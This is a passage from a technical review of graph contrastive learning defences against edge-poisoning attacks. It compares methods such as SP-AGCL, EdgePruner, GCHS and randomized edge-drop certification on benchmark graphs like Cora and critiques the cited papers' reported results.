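| Adversarial edges and the feature view | 68.4% | 64.7% | 68.6% |
| All three | 73.3% | 65.3% | 69.6% |
| No edges at all | 63.2% | 63.2% | 68.0% |

Adversarial edges alone gave no protection, and on CiteSeer they did harm. Under a 25% attack on Cora, the feature view added 14 points, and the rest of the defence added less than one. But under a 15% attack, word removal and the feature view were about equally useful, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

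### How much comes from relying less on edges

At a 25% budget on Cora, ARIEL reaches 52.8% and SP-AGCL 65.0%. But the version of GRACE without citation edges reaches 63.2%, only 1.8 points below SP-AGCL. The table compares the methods on more datasets.

| Dataset | SP-AGCL, no attack | ARIEL, 25% budget | SP-AGCL, 25% budget | GRACE without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.9% | 52.8% | 65.0% | 63.2% |
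| CiteSeer | 75.9% | 62.7% | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| PubMed | 85.5% | 70.7% | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| Amazon-Photo | 93.3% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 87.2% |
| Amazon-Computers | 89.1% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.7% | 88.1% | 92.3% | 92.1% |

On five of the six datasets, SP-AGCL ends up 0.2 to 2.6 points above the model without edges. On PubMed, it ends up nine points below, and it is already below at a budget of 5%. SP-AGCL therefore does not guarantee even the accuracy of using the features alone.

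Under heavy attack, most of SP-AGCL's advantage over ARIEL seems to come from relying less on the edges. According to In and colleagues, SP-AGCL did no better than ARIEL, and sometimes did worse, when $\lambda_2$ was small.

Under small attacks, however, SP-AGCL still benefits from the citations and loses less accuracy than GRACE does. In a 5% attack on Cora, it reached 82.2%, 19 points above the model without edges and 3.8 above GRACE. It had about half of that lead over GRACE without an attack.

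SP-AGCL's embeddings still depend on the poisoned edges, as the evasion results confirm. When it trained on clean Cora and the 25% attack came afterwards, it reached only 57.1%, about eight points less than under poisoning. This is the opposite of what the objection to ARIEL would suggest. It is probably because the citations and vocabulary mostly agree on a clean graph, so training does little to make the encoder rely on one more than the other. On a poisoned graph, the feature view conflicts with the false edges during training, and the encoder can adapt. The Cora evasion result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, but results on CiteSeer were also lower under evasion (65.6%) than under poisoning (69.6%).

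A GCN that used only the nearest-neighbour graph, for both training and the final embeddings, would be a more demanding baseline than a network with no edges. Inserted citations could not affect either one, but the GCN would still average over papers with similar words. If it matched SP-AGCL under heavy attack, the other three views would add nothing in that setting. In and colleagues tuned SP-AGCL's learning rate, view settings and loss weights but ran GRACE and ARIEL with published settings, so part of the gap may be due to tuning. Metattack did not target SP-AGCL, so an adaptive attack might do more damage, for example by inserting edges between papers on different topics with similar vocabularies, since such edges would be consistent with the feature view.

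### A feature view in the final embedding

SP-AGCL uses its feature view only in training. GCN-MLP, by Zhao and colleagues, also includes a feature-only part in the final embedding, and edges inserted after training can't change that part.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training the models on clean graphs and attacking them only afterwards. In the hardest tests, the attacker knew the model's weights and could change both edges and features, with a budget of 15%. On Amazon-Photo, GCN-MLP's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 90.6% under PGD. The accuracy of GraphACL, a contrastive method that also works without random alterations, fell from 93.3% to 30.9%.

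The result depends strongly on the attack. GCN-MLP lost 3 points of accuracy under PGD but 18 under PR-BCD, which lowered it to 75.4%. GCN-MLP was still far more accurate than GraphACL, which fell to 28.6% under PR-BCD, but testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

Other tests used graphs on which edges contribute less. Wisconsin has 251 nodes, and most of its edges join different classes. Under PR-BCD, GCN-MLP's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 73.5% on Wisconsin and from 73.8% to 52.2% on Cornell, a similar graph. These attacks also changed features, so the feature-only part was not immune. Running the feature-only network alone under the same attacks would show how much protection the combination adds.

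Some evidence from clean graphs is also relevant to poisoning. Zhao and colleagues separately measured accuracy on nodes whose neighbours all belong to other classes, which is the position an attacker tries to create. GCN-MLP classified 54.1% of these nodes correctly on PubMed and 39.1% on Cora, compared with 43.4% and 36.3% for GraphACL. However, these nodes occur naturally, and the rest of the graph is intact.

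The experiments leave open how GCN-MLP handles poisoning, which is the more important case for a fixed graph such as Cora.

### Random noise and spectral views

In and colleagues also ran ARIEL and SP-AGCL on Cora with random edges. The table compares the results with those under Metattack.

| Method on Cora | No change | Random edges, 20% | Random edges, 100% | Metattack, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
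| GRACE | 82.1% | 77.5% | 65.1% | 55.2% |
| ARIEL | 80.9% | 75.8% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| SP-AGCL | 83.9% | 81.3% | 76.8% | 66.2% |

ARIEL did better than GRACE against Metattack but worse against random edges at every level tested. Doubling the number of edges at random harmed ARIEL about as much as changing a fifth of them with Metattack. On CiteSeer, ARIEL also did better than GRACE against random edges, so training with adversarial views does not always make a model weaker against them. SP-AGCL lost 7 points on Cora when random edges doubled the number of edges, and almost 18 when Metattack changed 20% of them.

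The distinction between random and chosen edges matters for spectral methods, which build views from the large-scale structure of the graph. SPAN, for example, selects the edge changes that most shift the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix $L$ in the earlier measure of homophily. These eigenvalues reflect properties such as how well separated the clusters are. This is meant to make the encoder keep only information that survives large structural changes. If the graph is poisoned, its eigenvalues already reflect the inserted edges.

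Deng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SPGCL*, use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into independent patterns ordered by strength. SPGCL, which is unrelated to SP-AGCL despite the name, first deletes a fraction $p$ of the edges at random. It then approximates the remaining adjacency matrix by its $r$ strongest patterns, with singular values $\sigma_i$ and vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$. If $\Delta A$ contains the deleted edges, their effect on each singular value is approximately

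$$\Delta\sigma_i \approx u_i^\top\,\Delta A\, v_i .$$

SPGCL adds these corrections and computes a score for every absent edge:

$$\tilde A_{\text{score}} = \sum_{i=1}^{r}(\sigma_i+\Delta\sigma_i)\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

The edges with the highest scores go into the new view. A missing citation between two papers in a tightly connected group gets a high score. An important edge that the random step deleted also has a good chance of being restored.

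SPGCL is limited as a defence against inserted edges because it uses the scores only to add edges and removes edges only at random. When Deng and colleagues tested the effect of $p$, they used values up to 3%, so an inserted edge stays in the altered view at least 97% of the time. It is always in the other view, which is the original graph. SPGCL also trains with a classification loss on labelled nodes, so its results do not apply directly to label-free encoders.

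Deng and colleagues tested robustness by removing 20% or 30% of the edges at random, and did not insert any. They report that with 30% of the edges missing, accuracy on Cora dropped by 6.4% for SPGCL and 9.7% for a GCN. But their tables give SPGCL 83.1% on the full graph and 74.1% with 30% removed, a drop of 9.0 points, or 10.8%. The 6.4% figure matches the drop between 20% and 30% removal. Measured from the full graph, SPGCL lost slightly more than the GCN, which fell from 80.1% to 72.3%. On CiteSeer, SPGCL was four points ahead of the GCN on the full graph and 1.4 points behind it with 30% of the edges removed.

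## Removing suspicious edges

ARIEL and SP-AGCL change how the encoder trains but leave the inserted edges in the graph, so the frozen encoder still averages over them. A defender can instead delete edges that look false. This prevents the deleted inserted edges from doing harm in training or in the final averages, but it also removes some genuine edges.

### EdgePruner

EdgePruner, by Kato and colleagues, runs CLGA's gradient test in reverse. It looks for existing edges with a positive gradient, because removing one should lower the contrastive loss. It repeats three steps:

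1. Train the encoder on the current graph for a single pass.
2. Draw ten sets of random views and add up their gradients, as CLGA does.
3. Consider the edges that have a positive gradient and whose two ends have a feature similarity below a threshold $T$. Delete the one with the largest gradient and record the loss.

EdgePruner stops after deleting 10% of the edges, or earlier if no candidates remain. It then returns the graph that had the lowest loss along the way.

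The earlier example with two chains of papers, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, shows why this can work. After the attacker joins papers 3 and 4, the loss is 1.733. Deleting the false edge 3–4 lowers it to 1.703. Deleting the genuine edge 2–3 raises it to 1.745, because paper 3 then resembles the wrong chain even more. Deleting edge 1–2 leaves the loss unchanged. Only the false edge has a positive gradient, so EdgePruner deletes it.

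#### Results on six datasets

Kato and colleagues changed 10% of the edges with CLGA, then trained GCA and ARIEL with and without EdgePruner. Pruning improved both methods on all six datasets. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Dataset | GCA | GCA with EdgePruner | ARIEL | ARIEL with EdgePruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Amazon-Computers | 79.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
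| Amazon-Photo | 81.1% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Coauthor-CS | 81.3% | 90.9% | 85.4% | 89.1% |

On the other two, pruning raised ARIEL from 70.0% to 71.8% on CiteSeer and GCA from 88.7% to 93.0% on Coauthor-Physics.

The largest reported gains are 9.60 points over GCA without a defence and 5.55 points over ARIEL. Both come from a single result, the 90.9% on Coauthor-CS. The second gain compares GCA on a pruned graph with ARIEL on an unpruned one. The two graphs were probably also poisoned differently, since the attack targeted each method's own loss. ARIEL gained 3.8 points when it was trained on a pruned graph. Removing good edges also does little harm on Coauthor-CS, because its edges add almost nothing to accuracy.

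On clean graphs, EdgePruner lowered GCA's accuracy by 2.2 points on Cora and 2.4 on Amazon-Computers, but raised it on the two co-authorship networks. Under attack, it raised accuracy on Cora by 1.3 points, so a defender who does not know whether Cora is poisoned would benefit on average only if the chance of such an attack were above about 62%.

#### How many false edges it finds

Kato and colleagues also report how well the deletions matched the attack. Their figures fit the share of inserted edges that EdgePruner deleted. They describe the figures as the share of deleted edges that were false, but this cannot be right, because for ARIEL on CiteSeer it would mean that EdgePruner deleted about 268 false edges when the attack had inserted only 216.

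On that reading, EdgePruner with GCA found half of the 528 false edges on Cora and deleted at least as many genuine ones. On Coauthor-CS it found 80% of the false edges, which fits the large gain in accuracy there. On Amazon-Photo it found only 43 of 4,927, yet accuracy rose by 2.5 points. A version without the similarity threshold deleted only about 11 edges from that graph, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Deleting 11 of some 54,000 edges can hardly explain that gain, so part of it probably comes from another difference between the runs.

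#### The adaptive test

Kato and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knows about the 10% limit and changes 15% of the edges. EdgePruner still improved GCA on all six datasets, by between 1.4 points (Amazon-Photo) and 6.6 points (Coauthor-CS), and they conclude that it is immune to adaptive attacks. The test does not support such a strong conclusion, because the attack was ordinary CLGA with a larger budget and was not designed to choose edges that would pass the gradient test or the similarity threshold.

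### Judging edges with an encoder trained on them

EdgePruner judges edges with an encoder trained on those same edges, so a false edge affects the embeddings used to judge it. As the averaging example showed, the edge makes the two nodes it connects more alike, so a defender who compared their embeddings could mistake them for ordinary neighbours.

In *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained DGI on a poisoned version of Cora and measured how similar the embeddings were at the two ends of each edge. The genuine and false edges had much the same range of similarities. (Feng, Jing and colleagues, who developed ARIEL, are a different group.)

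Kato and colleagues reduce the problem by training for only one pass between deletions, so that the encoder adapts less to the false edges, and by checking the raw features, which an attack on the edges cannot change. On poisoned Cora, the average feature similarity was 0.167 across genuine edges and 0.029 across false ones. Without the feature-similarity threshold, EdgePruner found 26% of the false edges instead of 50%, and GCA reached 79.8%, slightly less than with no defence.

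Feature similarity does not cleanly separate false edges from genuine ones either. The threshold for Cora is 0.10, only about half a standard deviation below the average for genuine edges, so many genuine citations fall below it. On Amazon-Computers, false edges had an average similarity of 0.297 and genuine ones 0.495, with much overlap, and GCA did better without the threshold (82.6%) than with it (81.2%). Kato and colleagues also chose each threshold by accuracy on labelled validation nodes, so EdgePruner as tested relied on some labels.

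### GCHS: learning which edges to remove

Zhu, Ai and colleagues delete edges during training. Their method, GCHS (graph contrastive learning with homophily-driven sanitation view), gives every edge $e$ a removal probability $P_e$ and learns these probabilities together with the encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{P,\,\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(f_\theta(G_S),\,f_\theta(G_R)\big)+\eta\,\operatorname{tr}(X^\top L_S X).$$

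$G_S$ is the cleaned view, which GCHS makes by removing edges according to $P$. $G_R$ is an ordinary view with random deletions. The second term is $\delta_x$, the feature-based measure of homophily, computed on the cleaned view. It is low when connected nodes have similar features. The setting $\eta$ is the weight on this term.

**Sampling.** An edge is either in the view or not, so a tiny change in $P_e$ usually changes nothing and gives no gradient. GCHS therefore first computes a number between 0 and 1,

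$$m_e=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\log P_e+g)/\tau}},$$

where $g$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. It rounds $m_e$ to 1 (remove) or 0 (keep) to build the view, but ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. With the formula as printed, the true chance of removal is $1-e^{-P_e}$, so even an edge with $P_e=1$ stays in 37% of the draws.

GCHS requires the removal probabilities to add up to at most $\epsilon$. Without this limit, deleting every edge would minimise the homophily term, which is zero for a graph with no edges. After each step, GCHS brings the probabilities back within the limit in the same way as ARIEL.

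**Tuning without labels.** To choose $\eta$, Zhu, Ai and colleagues use a normalised-cut score. If $C$ records which of $K$ clusters each node belongs to, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\big((C^\top L C)\oslash(C^\top D C)\big),$$

where $\oslash$ divides the matrices entry by entry. It is roughly the share of a cluster's edges that lead out of the cluster. GCHS has no clusters, so it puts the embeddings in place of $C$, with every number squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and leaves out the constant $1/K$. It keeps the training step with the lowest score.

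For $\eta$ between 0.1 and 3, this score had a correlation of −0.89 with accuracy, but Zhu, Ai and colleagues list only three values in that range. The score also comes from the cleaned graph, so it can fall simply because GCHS has deleted more edges. A defender must still choose $\epsilon$ without knowing how many edges the attacker inserted.

GCHS computes the final embeddings from the cleaned graph, so its deletions, unlike SP-AGCL's feature view, also protect the last pass of the encoder.

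#### Results under Metattack and CLGA

The table gives accuracies with 20% of the edges changed. The competitors are seven contrastive methods, including ARIEL and SPAN.

| Dataset | GRACE, Metattack | Best competitor, Metattack | GCHS, Metattack | Best competitor, CLGA | GCHS, CLGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 41.2% | 57.3% | 68.8% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| CiteSeer | 47.6% | 51.7% | 62.7% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
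| Cora-ML | 31.6% | 37.4% | 56.4% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Amazon-Photo | 32.5% | 46.8% | 54.7% | 78.9% | 79.2% |

Under Metattack, GCHS leads the best competitor by 8 to 19 points. It also leads on Amazon-Computers (51.1% against 45.0%) and on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles (36.5% against 24.6%). Zhu, Ai and colleagues report a 40.17% lead over GRACE on Cora, but this is a relative figure, equivalent to 27.6 percentage points.

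The lead is much smaller under CLGA, at 0.3 to 2.2 points, because CLGA did less damage and GCHS had less to repair. With 5% of Cora's edges changed by CLGA, MVGRL scored higher than GCHS, at 80.1% compared with 79.1%. MVGRL makes a second graph by spreading each node's connections over a wider neighbourhood, then compares nodes with summaries of that graph.

GCHS loses little performance on clean graphs. It reached 80.0% on Cora, one point less than GRACE, and did best of all the methods on Amazon-Photo. A training step on Cora took 0.045 seconds, compared with 0.008 for GRACE and 0.084 for ARIEL.

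When Zhu, Ai and colleagues left out either part of the objective, the remaining part still improved on GRACE in most cases, but by less than both parts together. Under Metattack, the homophily term contributed more than the contrastive loss. This is useful because the homophily term, unlike the contrastive loss, does not depend on the poisoned encoder.

The comparison lacks a model that ignores the edges. Thakoor and colleagues tested such a model on Amazon-Photo, where it reached 78.5%, almost 24 points above GCHS under the strongest attack. Another, tested by In and colleagues on CiteSeer, also did better than GCHS. The set-ups differ, but the gap on Amazon-Photo is large enough to suggest that a defender would do better to delete every edge. Neither attack took the removal step into account, so an adaptive attack might lower GCHS's accuracy further.

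### Starting from a roughly cleaned graph

Feng, Jin and colleagues respond to the circularity by first deleting too many edges and then restoring those that seem safe. They begin with CoLA, an existing method for finding unusual nodes. CoLA learns to tell whether a small group of nodes was sampled from around a given node or from elsewhere. It processes the node's features separately from the group's, so the neighbours' features don't mix into the node's representation. A node that fits its surroundings badly gets a high anomaly score.

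The score of an edge is the sum of the scores of its two ends. This makes the first step crude, because one false edge can make a paper look anomalous and so cast suspicion on all its genuine citations. Feng, Jin and colleagues delete the highest-scoring edges and train DGI on the rough graph $G$ that remains. They then repeatedly put back a random selection of the deleted edges, which gives a candidate graph $G'$, and compute what they call the graph pollution degree:

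$$\text{GPD}=I\big(G;f_\theta(G)\big)-I\big(G';f_\theta(G')\big).$$

The method estimates both mutual-information terms with DGI's training objective. An encoder trained on a cleaner graph should fit polluted additions poorly, making the second term small and the difference large. If the difference is below 0.0005, $G'$ becomes the new clean graph. Either way, the encoder trains a little more before the next attempt.

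Their main test used poisoning by PGD. The table shows results with 20% of the edges changed.

| Dataset | DGI, no defence | Best competing defence | Feng, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60.3% | 63.5% | 67.0% |
| CiteSeer | 54.2% | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| PubMed | 42.8% | 50.1% | 54.7% |
| PolBlogs | 80.3% | 83.4% | 84.1% |

The method did best at every budget from 5% to 40%. Building the rough graph from the similarity of DGI's embeddings instead of CoLA's scores lowered accuracy, as expected from the circularity argument. But this comparison also lacks a feature-only baseline. On PubMed, GRACE without edges reached 82.4% in experiments by In and colleagues, while the cleaned graph gave only 66.5% even at a 5% budget.

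### Scoring edges without training a network

A newer method avoids the poisoned encoder by not training one. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, average each node's features once over its neighbours and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector $\tilde x_i$. They then compute a matrix of similarities and a complexity score:

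$$H_{ij}=\frac{\tilde x_i^\top\tilde x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(\tilde x_i^\top\tilde x_j)\big)}{2\pi},\qquad \text{GKC}=\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{N}.$$

Here $y$ contains the labels as numbers. GKC is high when nodes with similar averages have different labels. For example, for two nodes with a similarity of 0.9, GKC is about 2.3 if both labels are 1 and about 17 if one is 1 and the other is −1. Each edge's score is the absolute change in GKC when only that edge is removed. The defence deletes the edges with the highest scores.

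The method replaces real labels with pseudo-labels, which it gets by clustering the averaged features with the K-means algorithm. The clusters come from the poisoned graph, so some circularity remains. Accuracy depends little on the number of clusters, staying between 79.9% and 81.3% on attacked Cora with 2 to 30 clusters.

Jia and colleagues derive the score from an upper bound on a network's expected error. The derivation does not show that high-scoring edges are harmful, because the absolute value discards whether removing an edge raises or lowers GKC. Their bound for the graph after an edge is removed is also looser when that edge has a high score. The evidence that high-scoring edges are harmful is therefore mainly experimental. Metattack shifted the scores upwards, and deleting the highest-scoring edges from the attacked graphs preserved or improved accuracy, while deleting the lowest-scoring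 edges reduced it substantially.

When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, this cleaning raised a GCN's accuracy from 53.1% to 83.0%, close to its 83.7% on the clean graph. GCN-Jaccard reached 75.3%. On OGB-arXiv, accuracy with this cleaning was 58.6% under PR-BCD. All these networks learned from labels. To decide how much to delete, Jia and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 90% and kept the one with the best accuracy on labelled validation nodes. A defender could clean a graph the same way before contrastive training, but would need to choose the share without labels.

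### When pruning fails

#### Graphs without features

The blogs in PolBlogs have no features to compare, so Jia and colleagues mark GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard as inapplicable there. Feng, Jin and colleagues gave each blog a unique feature. Any two blogs then have a similarity of 0, so a threshold on raw-feature similarity deletes either every edge or none.

Averaging over neighbours, however, makes blogs with many links in common resemble each other. This lets the kernel method work on PolBlogs, where it raised a GCN's accuracy under Metattack from 63.1% to 82.7%. But the only evidence against a false link is then the pattern of the other links, which the attacker can also change.

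#### Genuine edges between unlike nodes

All these methods treat links between dissimilar nodes as suspicious, but most genuine edges in a heterophilous graph are links of this kind. If red nodes linked only to blue ones, for instance, GCHS's homophily term would favour deleting the genuine edges and keeping any red–red edge that an attacker had inserted. Feng, Jin and colleagues name their reliance on homophily as a limitation, and Jia and colleagues expect less benefit on heterophilous graphs. In an extreme case, GNNGuard removed every edge in Chameleon.

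#### False edges between similar nodes

According to *Adaptive Multi-Space Defense Framework Against Adversarial Attacks*, attackers can make a defence ineffective by obeying the constraints it relies on. Against EdgePruner on Cora, an attacker would insert edges only between papers whose similarity is above 0.10. If 1% of the roughly three million unlinked pairs on different topics qualified, the attacker would have 30,000 to choose from, more than fifty times as many as a 10% budget allows.

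Such edges are less harmful than edges between completely dissimilar papers, but not by much. In the averaging example, a node with one identical neighbour receives a false neighbour whose feature similarity to it is $c$. The similarity between its new and old averages is

$$\frac{2+c}{\sqrt{5+4c}}.$$

This is 0.894 for $c=0$ and 0.904 for $c=0.10$, so the attacker loses almost nothing by staying above the threshold. A stricter threshold would force the attacker to give up more, but it would also delete many more genuine citations, which have an average similarity of only 0.167 on Cora.

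#### Attacks on features as well as edges

If the attacker can also change the features, pruning edges by comparing features may be worse than not pruning at all. In *Adversarial Contrastive Graph Masked AutoEncoder Against Graph Structure and Feature Dual Attacks*, Shen, Shen and Pan (2025) changed 25% of the edges with Metattack and added random noise to the features at a rate of 50%. They compared their own defence, ACGMAE, with several others, including two that prune by similarity. DGI-Jaccard deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training DGI, and STABLE uses embeddings learned without labels to decide which edges to delete or add.

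| Method on Cora | No attack | Edges | Features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 82.0% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| DGI | 80.1% | 68.9% | 60.0% | 59.1% |
| DGI-Jaccard | 81.0% | 67.8% | 59.1% | 55.8% |
| STABLE | 83.1% | 77.4% | 75.8% | 48.1% |
| ACGMAE | 85.0% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 74.6% |

STABLE is 4.5 points better than GRACE when only the edges are attacked, but 14 points worse when the features are attacked too. DGI-Jaccard also does worse than plain DGI under both attacks on Cora and CiteSeer, though slightly better on PubMed. Noise in the features makes genuine neighbours look dissimilar, so a rule based on similarity deletes the wrong edges.

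ACGMAE keeps every edge in the graph. It hides the features of some nodes and trains the encoder to reconstruct them, both before and after masking further features chosen by their gradients. It also compares the attacked graph with one that links nodes with similar features. This comparison encourages each node to agree with itself and its neighbours, but weights each neighbour by the estimated probability that the two nodes belong to the same cluster. A false edge between clusters therefore has little effect on the loss. Under the double attack on Cora, this weighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 74.6%, a larger gain than the rest of the method produced. The encoder still averages over every edge in its final pass.

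This test used crude noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution for each of a paper's 1,433 features. The noise vector typically has a length of about 38, while the feature vector of a paper that uses 20 of the words has a length of only 4.5. A defender could spot such noise at once, because word counts are never negative or fractional.

A careful attacker could do more with much smaller changes. Suppose two papers use 20 words each and share none. Copying two words from each paper into the other raises their similarity from 0 to 0.18. A false citation between them would then pass EdgePruner's threshold and look slightly more plausible than the average genuine one.

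## Guarantees from random edge removal and graph partitioning

A defence that withstands CLGA and Metattack may still fail against a better attack. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed, for example that a paper's predicted topic stays the same whichever five edges an attacker adds. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably cannot change within the budget. It is a lower bound on the model's worst-case accuracy.

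Low certified accuracy does not prove that a successful attack exists, because the proof behind the certificate may be too weak. A certificate is useful only where it guarantees higher accuracy than the feature-only baseline, whose certified accuracy is the same for any number of edge changes.

### Robustness without labels

Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, introduced the first certificate for contrastive encoders, called randomized edgedrop smoothing (RES). Since the encoder has no classes, they define robustness by similarity. Let $h(v)$ be the embedding of a node and $h(v')$ its embedding after an attacker has added up to $k$ edges. The encoder is robust at this node if, for every such attack,

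$$s\big(h(v'),h(v^+)\big) > \max_{v^-} s\big(h(v'),h(v^-)\big),$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $v^+$ is the node's positive partner and $v^-$ ranges over its negatives. In other words, the attacked node must still resemble its partner more than it resembles any negative. This can be stricter than necessary, because a paper that moves closer to another paper on its own topic may still get the right label.

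Lin and colleagues then convert similarity into a probability that two samples match, using a curve fitted to the distances of the nearest negatives. In practice, they compute certificates by counting a classifier's votes rather than by using this curve.

### Voting over thinned graphs

To classify a node, RES makes many copies of the graph and deletes each edge in each copy independently with probability $p$. The frozen encoder embeds the node in every copy, a classifier assigns each embedding a class, and RES outputs the most common class. Lin and colleagues use 200 copies and a confidence level of 99.9% for the certificates.

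The guarantee comes from the copies in which every inserted edge has disappeared. Such a copy is exactly what thinning the clean graph could have produced, so the attack has no effect on its vote. If the attacker adds $k$ edges, they all disappear with probability $p^k$. At worst, the attack changes every other vote, which is a share of $1-p^k$. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the expected vote shares of the winning class and the runner-up on the clean graph, the prediction cannot change as long as

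$$q_A-q_B > 2\,(1-p^k).$$

The factor of 2 appears because the attack can move votes from one class to the other. The left side is at most 1, so the condition can hold only if $p^k$ is above one half.

| Chance of deleting each edge ($p$) | All 5 inserted edges disappear | All 10 disappear | Most insertions the bound can cover | Genuine Cora edges left per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | 0 | 3,695 |
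| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 6 | 528 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 13 | 264 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 68 | 53 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 692 | 5 |

With only 200 copies, the true vote shares are uncertain, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and there are seven classes. If all 200 votes agree, the winning class has a true share of at least 0.957 at the chosen confidence level, and the certificate covers five inserted edges. If 180 votes go to one class and the other 20 to another, the winning class's true share may be as low as 0.80, and the certificate covers three inserted edges.

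The formula that Lin and colleagues print is more cautious. It multiplies $p^k$ by

$$\binom{d}{e}\Big/\binom{d+k}{e},$$

where $d$ is the number of edges around the node before the attack and $e$ is the number left after thinning. This factor is the chance that none of the $e$ surviving edges is an inserted one. But $p^k$ already accounts for the disappearance of the inserted edges, so the formula counts the same event twice. The factor is never above 1, so the certificate remains valid but covers fewer edges than it could.

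### Why ordinary augmentation gives no such guarantee

GRACE deletes 20% to 40% of Cora's edges, and only during training. Taking a majority vote at test time over copies of the graph with edges randomly deleted would not help at these rates. If each edge is deleted with probability $p=0.3$, a single inserted edge survives in 70% of the copies, so it could decide the vote. Counting the copies that contain the inserted edge can't certify a prediction against even one insertion unless $p$ is above 0.5.

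High deletion rates hurt accuracy because they remove genuine edges too. At $p=0.9$, a paper with four neighbours loses all of them in 66% of the copies, so most votes depend on its words alone. Lin and colleagues reduce this harm by also deleting edges from one of the two views during training, so the encoder learns to give a paper a similar embedding when fewer of its citations remain. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked graphs.

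### What RES achieves

The table compares RES, applied to GRACE, with plain GRACE and ARIEL. The attacker used PR-BCD and could change 10% of the edges after training.

| Dataset | GRACE, clean | RES, clean | GRACE, attacked | ARIEL, attacked | RES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1% | 79.7% | 75.8% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| PubMed | 79.5% | 79.5% | 73.2% | 73.5% | 78.8% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 94.0% | 94.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 94.1% |
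| OGB-arXiv | 65.1% | 65.2% | 55.7% | 57.0% | 58.3% |

RES was the most accurate under attack on all four datasets. On Cora, however, the attack lowered GRACE's accuracy by little more than one point, whereas in tests by Guerranti and colleagues, the closely related GCA lost 22% of its clean accuracy to an adaptive PR-BCD attack with half this budget. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the encoder's architecture, so these results do not show how RES would perform against an attack designed for it.

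The difference was much larger when the attacker inserted as many fake nodes as there were target nodes. An attack called TDGIA lowered GRACE's accuracy on Cora to 22.4%, while RES's accuracy was 78.7%. On OGB-arXiv, RES fell to 46.9% and GRACE to 40.3%.

Certified accuracy is lower than these figures. On OGB-arXiv, RES certifies 43.96% of the test nodes against any ten added edges, about 21 points below its ordinary clean accuracy. A certificate for ten edges requires $p$ above 0.933, so each copy loses more than 93% of its edges. At $p=0.999$, certified accuracy hardly depends on the number of inserted edges, but a thinned copy of Cora has only about five edges left, and the model is close to using features alone. Lin and colleagues compare certified accuracy across values of $p$ but not with a feature-only network. They also tested versions of RES that were given no edges at prediction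 time. These were less accurate, so the few surviving edges contribute to accuracy at $p=0.9$.

### From the encoder to the classifier

Lin and colleagues try to extend the guarantee to downstream tasks with a theorem that a classifier will most likely assign the right class if an embedding is closer to its positive partner than to any negative. The proof does not establish this for individual nodes, because it relies on an inequality between average losses and sets no condition on the classifier, which could draw its boundaries in the wrong place.

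The certificates do not depend on this theorem, because the argument about disappearing edges applies to any fixed encoder followed by any fixed classifier. The votes come from the classifier itself, so the guarantee is narrower than the label-free definition suggests. It covers one classifier on one task, and using the same embeddings for another classification task requires new certificates. It does not cover link prediction or clustering.

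### Why the proof does not cover poisoning

RES defends only against evasion. Lin and colleagues train the encoder on a clean graph and use graphs poisoned by CLGA only at test time. The proof requires the encoder and classifier to be the same before and after the attack. Edges that an attacker inserts into the training graph can change the weights of both, and removing those edges later does not restore the weights.

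Some of RES's robustness on Cora may also come from memorizing the clean graph, a general problem that Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn about in *AuditVotes*. RES trains the encoder to match a view with many edges removed to a fuller one, so the encoder could learn to recover, from a paper's words, some of the information that its clean citations provided.

In principle, the vote could cover poisoning if the defender trained a separate encoder and classifier on every thinned copy. But then $k$ would have to include every inserted edge in the graph, not just those near one node, since any of them can affect training. For a 1% budget on Cora, which is 52 edges, $p^k$ is only 0.004 at $p=0.9$. To keep it above one half, $p$ would have to exceed 0.986, which would leave about 70 of Cora's 5,278 edges in each copy.

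### Reducing the cost of heavy noise

AuditVotes improves an existing method, SparseSmooth, which adds random edges to the copies as well as deleting existing ones. The additions help defend against insertions by hiding the attacker's edges among random ones. In the main test, the method adds each absent edge with probability 0.2 and deletes each existing one with probability 0.6. An inserted edge therefore raises the chance that its pair of nodes is connected in a copy from 20% to 40%. Under RES at the same deletion rate, the chance would rise from 0% to 40%, so a copy containing the edge could only have come from an attacked graph.

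The certificate can then cover many more edges. Lai and colleagues use 10,000 copies, and if all the votes agree, the winning class still has about 85% of the vote after any 20 insertions.

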